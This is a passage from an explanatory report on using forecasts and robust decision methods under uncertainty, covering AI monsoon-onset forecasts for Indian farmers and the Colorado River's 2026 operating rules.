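Insurance limits the loss from a wrong belief but, unlike a forecast, does not change the belief. Farmers who expected early rain invested more when they had insurance, whereas the forecast led farmers with the same expectation to plant less land. Farmers who expected late rain did not respond to insurance.

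### Whether the forecast made farmers better off

It is unclear from farm profits whether the forecast made farmers better off. Farmers who had expected late rain spent $442 more on inputs because of the forecast, but their profits did not rise. Floods in July, which the forecast did not cover, destroyed some of their crops. Among those who reported no flood losses, the forecast raised profits by an estimated $498, with a standard error of $518. Farmers who had expected early rain earned about $401 less from farming, and their other business profits rose by only an estimated $80.

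The researchers also combined consumption, assets, livestock and savings into one welfare index. The forecast raised this index by 0.06 standard deviations, just enough to be statistically significant. Food spending per person rose by 7%, but the increase is not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the forecast changed what farmers planted, but weaker evidence that it made them better off.

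The farmers' willingness to pay is also hard to interpret. In an earlier summary, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues took it as a sign of high value that farmers would pay as much for the forecast as for the insurance. In the 2025 version, they report that farmers would pay little for either. Farmers may have bid low for the forecast because they could hear it from a neighbour for free.

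Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that one season's profits cannot measure a forecast's value. In their example, the chance of drought is 10%, and a farmer's satisfaction is the square root of income. Without insurance, the farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 and 16 respectively.

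Without a forecast, the farmer does best to skip the insurance, which gives an average income of 90 and an average satisfaction of 9. If a forecast puts the chance of drought at 50% in one year out of five and at zero in the others, the farmer buys insurance only after a warning. Average satisfaction then rises to 9.3, but average income falls to 89.7, so the forecast would look harmful in a study that measured only income.

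One proposal is to measure whether farmers change their decisions, rather than whether their profits rise. If the forecast is calibrated and accounts for what farmers already know, a farmer who understands it will change plans only when that improves the expected result. This test can be more sensitive than one based on profits, since later floods and price changes affect profits but not the choice of what to sow. However, a farmer who misunderstands the forecast may also change plans, so the test depends on checking that farmers understood it.

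### Working backwards from the planting decision

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted weekly forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The researchers who developed the forecasts began with the planting decision and used it to choose what to predict, how far ahead and where.

The forecasts needed a definition of the monsoon's start, or onset, based on when farmers could safely sow. The chosen definition requires five rainy days in a row with at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place, and no ten-day period with less than 5 millimetres of rain in the next 30 days. It also excludes any rain before the monsoon reaches Kerala, because farmers in focus groups said they did not regard April and May rain as the monsoon.

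The forecasts gave the probability that the monsoon would begin in each of the next four weeks, or later. A forecast for the next few days can help a farmer pick a day to sow, but it comes too late for many decisions about seed and crops. Weekly updates let the forecast improve as the monsoon approached.

Each forecast covered an area of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, roughly 200 kilometres across. The researchers left out areas where onset dates varied too much from place to place for one forecast to suit everyone. They also avoided areas where dry spells often followed the first rains, and considered how well the weather models performed in each area.

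### Testing the weather models

AI weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next. They need much less computing power than models that solve the equations of physics, and several are freely available. The usual tests measure how well the models predict quantities such as air pressure high in the atmosphere, which are little help to a farmer deciding when to plant.

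Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested how well six AI models and one physics-based model predicted local onset. They started forecasts twice a week from early May, since a real forecaster wouldn't know when the rain would come. This let them measure errors in the date and also count missed onsets and false alarms, which can lead farmers to sow too early. For this test they left out the rule about later dry spells, because applying it to an onset 15 days away would require a 45-day rainfall forecast. They counted only rain after June 2, which removed about 74% of false onsets.

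Each place has only one monsoon onset a year, and the models were trained on most years since 1979, so few years were left for testing. The researchers therefore added tests on 1965 to 1978, although weather records from before satellites are less accurate. For 2019 to 2024, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead in central India were about two days more accurate than the historical average date. At 16 to 30 days, they were generally no better than the average date.

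No model was best on every measure, but four were ruled out for practical reasons. One could not start from up-to-date weather data, another had too little skill several weeks ahead, a third sometimes predicted no monsoon onset all summer, and the fourth took too long to test on many past years. That left AIFS, from the European weather centre ECMWF, and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines AI with physics.

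### Adding what farmers already know

The historical average is a poor stand-in for what a farmer believes in a late year. If the rains usually start in mid-June and have not come by the end of the month, the farmer knows that they are still to come. Aitken and colleagues built this knowledge into a simple statistical model:

P(onset next week | no onset yet) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset yet)

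The probabilities on the right come from more than a century of rainfall records. In one area of southern India, the monsoon rains start in the week after June 26 in 9% of years. But they start after June 26 in only about 21% of years, so if they have not started by then, the probability that they will start in the next week is 42%.

Some farmers replace their own beliefs with the forecast, so a forecast less accurate than those beliefs can make them worse off. The researchers therefore required their forecasts to beat this model of farmers' expectations, not just the historical average. The AI models did not do so on their own beyond about a week ahead.

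The final system used a regression to combine the two AI models with the model of expectations. It gave a predicted wet spell more weight when lasting rain was likely for the time of year, and less when a dry spell would probably follow. It could also rely on the AI models for the next week and more on the historical record for later weeks. In tests on 2000 to 2024, it beat every fixed weighted average of the three sources, even when the weights were chosen afterwards to favour the average.

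For the coming week, the combined forecast's Brier score was about 25% better than that of the historical record and 15% better than that of the expectations model. Much of the apparent improvement over the historical record therefore came from taking into account that the rain had not started yet, which farmers could see for themselves. The advantage over the expectations model was smaller for later weeks but lasted for all four.

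These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the AI models and the form of the regression partly by how well they did in the same years. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, though the researchers expect its effect to be small. When tested on data from 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks.

### The pause of 2025

The 2025 monsoon reached the Indian mainland on May 24, eight days early. By May 29 it had stopped moving north, and it did not resume for more than two weeks. A farmer in central India who sowed because of the early arrival could have lost the seedlings.

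Both AI models predicted the early rain and the long dry spell in forecasts started on May 20. Masiwal and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted local onset in central India that year.

| 2025 forecasts | Historical average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarm rate, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
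| Missed onsets, 1–15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarm rate, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Missed onsets, 16–30 days ahead | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

Up to 15 days ahead, both models did far better than using the average date. Beyond 15 days, AIFS did worse than the average date on all three measures and NeuralGCM did better on two, which is why the programme did not send out either model's forecasts directly.

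In 2025, the combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than the historical record's, a much larger advantage than in most years. The gap was mainly due to the historical record doing unusually badly, as the forecast was about as accurate as usual. The same pause affected many areas at once, so the 2025 result is closer to one successful test than to dozens of independent ones.

The programme also had problems with timing. In seven areas, the rains had already begun by the farming definition before the first message went out. Messages continued until the India Meteorological Department declared that the monsoon had arrived, but the department's definition is based partly on winds and can give a different date from the farming one.

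The ministry later surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar by telephone and reported that 31% to 52% had changed their planting decisions, mainly about when to prepare the land and sow. This evidence is much weaker than the trial's. The survey had no control group, so we can't tell how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway after seeing the rain stop, and some may have given the answer they thought the ministry wanted.

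### The 2026 season

In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based forecasts of monsoon onset. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the forecasts cover 3,196 blocks, the administrative units below a district, in 15 states and one union territory. Like the 2025 forecasts, they give probabilities up to four weeks ahead and are updated every week.

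On May 15, the department predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on May 26, five days earlier than usual (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, 2026). It arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin of error had passed (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). By June 17, rainfall across India was nearly 40% below normal (The Straits Times, *India monsoon starts almost 40% short as El Nino curbs rain*, 2026). Saha and colleagues write that the delay gave small farmers who lack irrigation less time to sow.

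Neither the error in Kerala nor the success of 2025 is good evidence of how well the new local forecasts work. The Kerala error concerned one date at the southern tip of the country. The new system differs from the one used in 2025, and a block is far smaller than the areas for which Aitken and colleagues measured skill. A fair test would compare the probabilities for each block with the actual onset dates, and with what farmers there would have expected without the forecasts.

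The department was more successful in anticipating a dry season. Sangomla (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño shadow*, reports that the department gave a 60% chance of deficient rainfall. Even if the season ends dry, we would learn little about whether 60% was the right figure, because checking that requires many such forecasts.

### One forecast for farmers with different costs

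The 2025 programme designed its forecast around a decision but, unlike the route-choice experiments, did not train the forecast to minimize the cost of that decision. It could not have done so for 38 million farmers, because the forecaster doesn't know who has irrigation, savings or a relative with a job in town. This is the strongest argument for keeping forecasting separate from deciding, since the forecaster can supply calibrated probabilities and let each farmer weigh them against their own costs.

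Suppose two farmers, one with some irrigation and one without, must decide whether to sow after the first rain or wait. Waiting costs each of them 10. If a dry spell follows, the farmer with irrigation loses 20 by sowing early and the other loses 50. By the cost-loss rule, the farmer with irrigation should wait if the chance of a dry spell is above 50%, and the other should wait if it is above 20%. The forecast chance is 10%, 30% or 60%, equally often, and dry spells occur as often as forecast in each case.

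| What the farmers receive | Average cost with irrigation | Average cost without irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| A warning when the chance is above 50% | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| A warning when the chance is above 20% | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| The probability | 6.0 | 8.3 |

The probability helps both farmers, but each warning helps only one. Aitken and colleagues prove more generally that replacing the probabilities in a calibrated forecast with a simpler message can never make a farmer better off on average, and can make some worse off. Their proof assumes that farmers understand the probabilities and that one farmer's choice does not affect another's income. If a forecast of early rain led millions of farmers to plant cotton, the price of cotton could fall, and farmers would need more than the weather forecast to decide what to plant.

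### Decision calibration

A forecast with several possible outcomes is hard to calibrate fully. If the monsoon forecaster rounds each of the five probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 1,001 possible forecasts. Full calibration requires the outcomes that follow each of these forecasts to occur as often as predicted, and most of the forecasts would be issued too rarely to check.

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement called decision calibration. Let *z* be the action a user chooses after seeing the forecast, *Y* the actual outcome and *Ŷ* an outcome drawn at random from the forecast probabilities. The requirement is

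E[c(z, Y)] = E[c(z, Ŷ)]

The left side is the user's actual average cost, and the right side is the average cost the user would expect from the forecasts. The two must be equal for every user's cost function *c*, and for every user's way of choosing *z*.

A user then has no reason to distrust the forecast. Suppose farmer A wonders whether to copy farmer B, who is more cautious. Based on the forecast, A's own rule should cost A no more than B's rule would. Since the expected costs of both rules equal their actual costs, this is also true in reality.

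A farmer deciding whether to sow or wait splits forecasts into two groups, one for each action. The forecast only needs to be right on average within each group. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm looks for users for whom the forecast is wrong on average within a group, corrects it for those groups, and repeats. They proved that if users have a limited number of actions, the data required grows much more slowly with the number of outcomes than it does for full calibration. In tests on classifying skin lesions and everyday images, their method led to better decisions than existing methods did.

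Decision calibration's guarantee covers only the users the forecaster designed it for. Suppose the true chance of a dry spell is always 50%, but the forecast is 40% half the time and 60% the other half. A farmer who waits whenever the forecast is above 30% always waits, and for that farmer the forecast is right on average. A farmer with a threshold of 55% waits after every forecast of 60%, although the true chance never justifies waiting. Requiring decision calibration for all possible users and any number of actions amounts to requiring full calibration, and so needs as much data.

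A decision-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In the example with two farmers, a forecaster who always gave the average chance of 33% would be perfectly calibrated, but both farmers would pay the same as with no forecast. The guarantee also holds only on average over all places, so a forecast that is too high in one district and too low in another can pass the test and still mislead farmers in both. Wisconsin's scores were likewise further off for some groups of students than for others.

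Finally, decision calibration assumes that people choose the best action given the probabilities. Suppose the farmer without irrigation reads a 30% chance of a dry spell as "it won't happen" and sows. The average cost rises from 8.3 to 10, and the forecast is worth nothing to that farmer. A plain warning at 20% would have been better. Aitken and colleagues note that people can use probabilities, but that how well they understand them depends on the wording and context. The programme therefore used focus groups to help design its messages. A message could also give the probability with advice for different circumstances, such as waiting to sow if the farmer can't afford a second sowing.

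## Operating the Colorado River without agreed probabilities

The Colorado River's managers have to write rules that may last 20 years. Nobody can check a probability for the river's average flow over the next 20 years the way a forecaster can check monsoon probabilities against decades of past seasons, because the climate is changing and the record contains only a few periods of that length.

About 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico depend on the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation, an agency of the US Department of the Interior, manages the river's two largest reservoirs. Water flows from Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. Lake Mead supplies Mexico and the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada. The Upper Basin states are Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming.

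The managers measure water in acre-feet, each enough to cover an acre one foot deep (about 1,233 cubic metres). A 1922 compact gave each half of the basin 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year. According to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*, the negotiators assumed an average inflow of 18 maf a year. Since 2000 the average has been 12.4 maf.

### Rules tied to lake levels

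In 2007 the department adopted operating rules that would run until 2026. Each August, the Bureau projected the levels of both lakes for the following January 1, using a model run called the 24-Month Study. Lake Powell's projected level determined how much water to release from it, often 8.23 maf a year, but usually 7.48 maf if the projected level was between 3,525 and 3,575 feet above sea level. Lake Mead's projected level determined the cuts for Arizona and Nevada.

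| Projected level of Lake Mead | Cut for the year (maf) |
|---|---|
| Above 1,075 feet | 0 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 0.333 |
| 1,025 to 1,050 feet | 0.417 |
| Below 1,025 feet | 0.5 |

An error in one year's projection does limited damage because the next projection starts from the actual lake levels, but an error in the long-range outlook is more serious if the rules depend on it. The flow at Lees Ferry, just below Glen Canyon Dam, averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, after correcting for dams and water use upstream. The average for 2000 to 2024 was 2.2 million acre-feet lower, a gap more than four times the largest cut in the 2007 rules.

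The Bureau of Reclamation had tested those rules mainly on flows resampled from the historical record. Its *Analysis of Hydrologic Variability Sensitivity* (2007) also used flows reconstructed from tree rings, but only to check the main results. In the Bureau's *Climate Technical Work Group Report* (2007), its climate advisers suggested that a qualitative discussion of climate change might be enough for plans of less than 20 years, and that natural swings in the river's flow could matter more over such a period.

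In *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final environmental review for the next set of rules, the Bureau of Reclamation concedes that earlier projections failed to show how much danger the reservoirs were in, which is partly why the rules protected them too little from the drought.

The states and the federal government agreed on further measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024, but the lakes kept falling. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) describes the emergency steps that followed, which were meant mainly to keep Lake Powell above 3,490 feet. Below that level, Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that may be unreliable in prolonged use. In spring 2026, after the smallest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, the department decided to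 send up to 1 maf to Lake Powell from a reservoir upstream. It also cut the year's planned release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 maf, to 6 maf. By August, the two lakes together held 12.5 maf, the least since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963.

### Why the Bureau stopped relying on risk percentages

To estimate a risk, planners usually simulate the river over many possible sequences of yearly flows, called traces. They then calculate the share of traces in which something goes wrong, such as Lake Powell falling below 3,490 feet. That share depends heavily on which traces they choose.

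Suppose a plan fails if the river's average flow over ten years is below 12 maf, and ten-year averages have a standard deviation of 1.3 maf around the long-run mean. If the long-run mean is 14.6 maf, the risk of failure is about 2%. If it is 12.4 maf, the risk is about 38%. If a planner reports only one of these risks, readers can't see how much it depends on the assumed mean.

The Bureau of Reclamation began investing in better long-range predictions in 2004 but saw only limited improvement. Most projections are for a drier river, but they differ on how much drier and how soon. The Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft review, says that scientists have no agreed way to put probabilities on future flows. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know or do not agree on the model or the probabilities. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges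 of Long-Term Planning* (2022) notes that people in the basin also have conflicting goals.

### How robust decision making works

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND set out an approach to such problems that is now known as robust decision making. Planners start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, instead of choosing the best plan for a forecast. The Bureau first used these methods with RAND in a 2012 study of the basin's water supply and demand.

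An invented reservoir shows the steps. It holds 12 units of water and must not fall below 4 at any time in the next ten years. Its users take 13 units a year, and nobody knows the average inflow.

The planners first propose a plan, such as letting people use 13 units a year whatever happens. They then simulate it in many possible futures with different inflows and look for the conditions under which it fails. For simplicity, suppose the inflow is the same every year within each future. The reservoir can lose at most 8 units over ten years, or 0.8 a year, so the plan fails if the inflow is below 12.2 units a year. Real models have many uncertain inputs, so a computer searches for a short description of the futures that cause failure.

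The planners use what they learn to revise the plan. A permanent cut to 12 units a year would fail only if the inflow were below 11.2. Using 13 units a year until storage falls to 8, and 11 units a year after that, would fail only if the inflow were below about 10.5. Finally, the planners compare what each plan protects with how much it cuts total water use over ten years.

| Yearly inflow | Always use 13 | Always use 12 | Use 13, then 11 once storage falls to 8 |
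|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Succeeds, no cuts | Succeeds, 10 units cut | Succeeds, no cuts |
| 12 | Fails | Succeeds, 10 units cut | Succeeds, 12 units cut |
| 11 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds, 16 units cut |
| 10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

No plan survives an inflow of 10, so the planners might add a second, deeper cut and go through the steps again.

The last column shows an adaptive plan. It specifies a trigger point, here a storage level of 8, and the action to take when the reservoir reaches it. This is a form of recourse, but the planners choose the rule by testing it over many futures instead of minimizing an expected cost. The plan spares water users in good futures and protects the reservoir in worse ones.

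An adaptive plan works only if the trigger comes early enough and the response is large enough. If inflow were 11 and users needed three years to reduce their consumption, the reservoir would fall from 8 units to 2 before the savings began. The 2007 rules also had triggers, but the cuts were too small for the drought that followed.

### Four hundred futures for the river

For the new review, the Bureau of Reclamation tested plans on 400 traces from five sources. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how the Bureau's analysts chose the traces.

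| Source of the flows | Traces |
|---|---|
| Resampled flows from 1988 to 2023 | 36 |
| Climate models | 64 |
| A long-term drying trend with large swings from year to year | 100 |
| Resampled flows from a drought of 1576 to 1600, reconstructed from tree rings | 50 |
| Older climate models, with wet and dry years ordered as in tree-ring records | 150 |

The analysts used all the available traces from the first three sources. They picked the other 200 with an algorithm that repeatedly adds the trace least like those already chosen. This fills gaps in the range of conditions, but as a result the number of traces of each kind does not indicate how likely that kind is. Average flows over 2027 to 2060 run from about 8 to 20 maf a year, and about half the traces are drier than the 1988–2024 average of 13 maf.

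The Bureau measured a plan's robustness by the share of futures in which it meets a goal:

robustness = (number of futures in which the plan meets the goal) / (number of futures tested)

One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, which is 10 feet above the critical level. The draft review contained more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability, covering 17 subjects, including water deliveries, electricity, fish and air quality.

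The analysts also looked for the conditions in which each plan was likely to fail. In the draft, they used a machine-learning algorithm to test statistics such as the driest single year and the driest ten-year period. For each statistic, the algorithm searched for a cut-off at which about 90% of the futures classed as safe really were safe. The analysts then kept the statistic that best predicted failure.

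The table shows the final review's results for five plans and for "no action", which the law requires the Bureau to consider. The robustness scores cover 2027 to 2039. The last column covers 2027 to 2036 and shows the average flow below which Lake Powell would probably drop under 3,500 feet at least once.

| Plan | Largest yearly cut (maf) | Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead stays above 975 feet | Average flow that threatens Lake Powell (maf) |
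|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by legal priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

The driest ten-year period on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf. A repeat would probably push Lake Powell below 3,500 feet under any of the first three plans. Under the last three, the lake would probably fall that low only in a drier decade than any on record. But the Bureau of Reclamation estimates that 2017 to 2026 will average only about 11.5 maf, which would be a new record low.

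The two measures for Lake Powell can give different rankings. Basic Coordination can withstand a slightly lower average flow than Supply Driven, but it succeeds in fewer futures. The measures cover different periods, and average flow predicts failure imperfectly because a few very dry years in a row can do more harm than the same shortage spread over a decade.

Better protection for the lakes generally requires larger cuts. Protecting one lake can also leave the other less protected, because water held back in Lake Powell does not reach Lake Mead. A version of the Supply Driven plan that shares cuts in proportion to use scored 81% for Lake Mead, the highest score for that lake, but only 35% for Lake Powell.

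In the driest futures, with average flows below 10 maf, no plan does well on every measure. Maximum Operational Flexibility keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 87% of months, the Preferred plan in 62% and Basic Coordination in 20%. But even the three most protective plans leave Lake Mead below 975 feet in 49% to 59% of months.

### Choosing by regret

Robustness scores describe the trade-offs but do not determine which plan to choose. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is one rule for choosing that needs no probabilities. The planner calculates each plan's regret in each future and picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

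Suppose a water agency can either keep deliveries at their present level or cut them early, and the invented costs are as follows.

| | Wet future | Middling future | Dry future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping deliveries | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Cost of cutting early | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Regret of keeping deliveries | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Regret of cutting early | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The largest regret is 12 for keeping deliveries and 5 for cutting early, so cutting early is the minimax regret choice. Robust optimization, which is used in power scheduling, compares the worst costs instead. These are 20 for keeping deliveries and 8 for cutting early, so the choice here would be the same.

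Suppose the agency accepts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three futures. Keeping deliveries has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.2. Cutting early has an expected cost of 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.9. An agency following the expected-cost rule would therefore keep deliveries.

The rules disagree because minimax regret ignores how unlikely the dry future is. That is a serious fault if the agency has good probabilities. If it does not, the close result is a reason for caution. Cutting early becomes cheaper once the probability of the dry future exceeds about 0.24, assuming the relative probabilities of the wet and middling futures stay the same. Few people could defend an estimate of 0.2 for the next few decades firmly enough to rule out 0.25.

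Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which of the other plans is chosen. Suppose the agency adds the option of increasing deliveries, which would bring a gain of 8 in the wet future but cost 10 in the middling one and 40 in the dry one. Its largest regret is 32, so the agency would not choose it. But the best result in the wet future is now a gain of 8, which raises the largest regret of cutting early from 5 to 13. The largest regret of keeping deliveries is still 12, so the agency would now keep them.

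### Weights in disguise

Bayesians, who hold that a rational decision-maker should put probabilities on anything uncertain, object that these methods only hide the probabilities. A plan's robustness score over 400 futures equals its probability of success if all 400 are equally likely. The analysts say they do not intend the score as a probability, but anyone who ranks plans by it treats it as one.

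The choice of futures can change how plans rank. Suppose Plan A meets its goals in 90% of wetter futures and 20% of drier ones, while Plan B meets its goals in 70% of wetter futures and 50% of drier ones. If half the futures are wetter, Plan B ranks higher because it meets its goals in 60% of all futures, compared with 55% for Plan A. If 70% are wetter, Plan A ranks higher, with 69% compared with 64%.

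The Bureau of Reclamation made such a choice when its analysts removed 996 of the 5,600 candidate traces for being too wet, before picking the final 150. The Bureau explains that they did not want "dubious high flows" to make the whole set wetter. The analysts may well have been right, but calling a flow dubious is a judgement about how likely it is.

The pass mark also involves weights, because it treats all failures as equally bad. A plan that lets Lake Powell fall one foot below 3,500 feet for a single month fails, and so does one that nearly empties the lake. A plan with frequent small failures can therefore score worse than one with rare disasters, as can happen with chance constraints in power scheduling. The Bureau reduced this problem by reporting results for several lake levels and for the size of the cuts.

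Defenders of the method reply that parties who reject each other's probabilities can still agree on a plan. In the water agency example, someone who puts the probability of a dry future at 0.3 and someone who puts it at 0.45 should both want to cut early. They need to agree only that the probability is above 0.24. As with routes, a disagreement about probabilities matters only if it leads to different decisions.

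The search for conditions of failure supports this reply better than the robustness scores do. If the Preferred plan is in danger when the ten-year average flow is below about 10.1 maf, both optimists and pessimists can use that fact. The analysts fitted this figure to the futures they tested, so it depends somewhat on those futures, but much less than a percentage does.

Someone must still judge whether a flow below 10.1 maf is likely enough to worry about. The Bureau of Reclamation calls the Preferred plan "reasonably unlikely" to fail in this way in the next ten years, because no ten-year period on record has been so dry. This is an informal probability based on the same historical record that misled planners in 2007. Robust decision making still requires such judgements, but it shows the parties which ones affect the choice.

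### The decision of August 2026

The seven states did not agree on a plan. The Lower Basin states wanted mandatory cuts across the whole basin. The Upper Basin states replied that their users already take less when the snowpack is poor, and that operations should follow the river's actual supply. Agreeing on the probabilities would not have resolved this dispute, which was about who should give up water. In the regret table, one agency bears every loss, but a plan for the river can have a low total loss and still be bad for a particular state.

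On August 21, 2026, the Department of the Interior adopted the Preferred plan, a ten-year framework under which it will normally write new operating rules every two years. The framework allows cuts of up to 3 maf a year in the Lower Basin states and yearly releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 maf. The department promised to give priority to any plan the states agree on later.

The framework also requires the department to consult the states, the tribes and others about further action if a 24-Month Study shows Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet by the following spring. The same requirement applies if Lake Mead is projected to fall below 1,000 feet within 12 months.

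The Lake Mead trigger uses the "most probable" projection, so the risk of a lower level can be large before the consultation begins. To allow for levels below the projection, the trigger is 50 feet above the level at which Hoover Dam stops generating power. The department chose a larger margin than at Lake Powell because it must deliver water orders it has already approved. The margin works like the reserve a grid operator holds above a point forecast.

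These triggers start a discussion, whereas the one in the invented reservoir starts a cut. The department can therefore adapt its response to events, but that response is hard to predict or to test in a model. For the review, the Bureau had to simulate one possible set of rules, so the Preferred plan's scores show what the framework could achieve if the department adopted those rules.

The first two-year rules, for 2027 and 2028, cut deliveries by 760,000 acre-feet a year in Arizona, 440,000 in California and 50,000 in Nevada (Western Water's *The Decision* (2026)). The total, 1.25 million acre-feet a year, is two and a half times the largest cut in the 2007 rules. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) puts Arizona's loss at about 27% of its supply from the river. Colorado, an Upper Basin state, faces no mandatory cuts (KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory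 cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026)).

The new rules were due to take effect by October 1, 2026, and the department plans to issue the next set in August 2028. In December 2026, the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* described failed negotiations between the states and new lawsuits. The group's chair, Doug Kenney, wrote that judges' decisions were replacing bargaining.

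### Tests of the method

Planners on the Colorado have used these methods. The Bureau of Reclamation built a website where anyone could design a plan for the two lakes and test it over thousands of possible futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 plans. The Bureau says the tool played a major role in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility, the plan that scored highest for Lake Powell. The Environmental Defense Fund, a conservation group, welcomed the approach in its comments on the draft review. This shows that people found the method useful, but not that it led to better decisions.

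In a study published in 2017, Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a plan for managing a fishery, giving some of them forecasts with probabilities and others scenarios without probabilities. Those who saw scenarios more often chose plans that did well over the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The way planners present uncertainty therefore affects what people choose. The study does not establish that the scenario group chose better, since a plan that does well over a wide range of futures can have a higher expected cost than one based on good probabilities.

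The next ten years on the Colorado will be a poor test of the method because they will bring only one sequence of flows. If they are wet, almost any plan will look adequate, and if they are very dry, even a well-chosen one may fail. Researchers could learn more by applying the method using only the data available in 2007 and checking whether it would have favoured larger cuts. The Bureau already had the tree-ring records then, so its planners could have included severe droughts among their main futures.

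More frequent decisions would allow a stronger test. Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, discuss using the same methods when operators have only hours or days to decide how much water to release around a storm. These decisions recur at many dams, so researchers could compare the methods with ordinary forecast-based operation over many storms.
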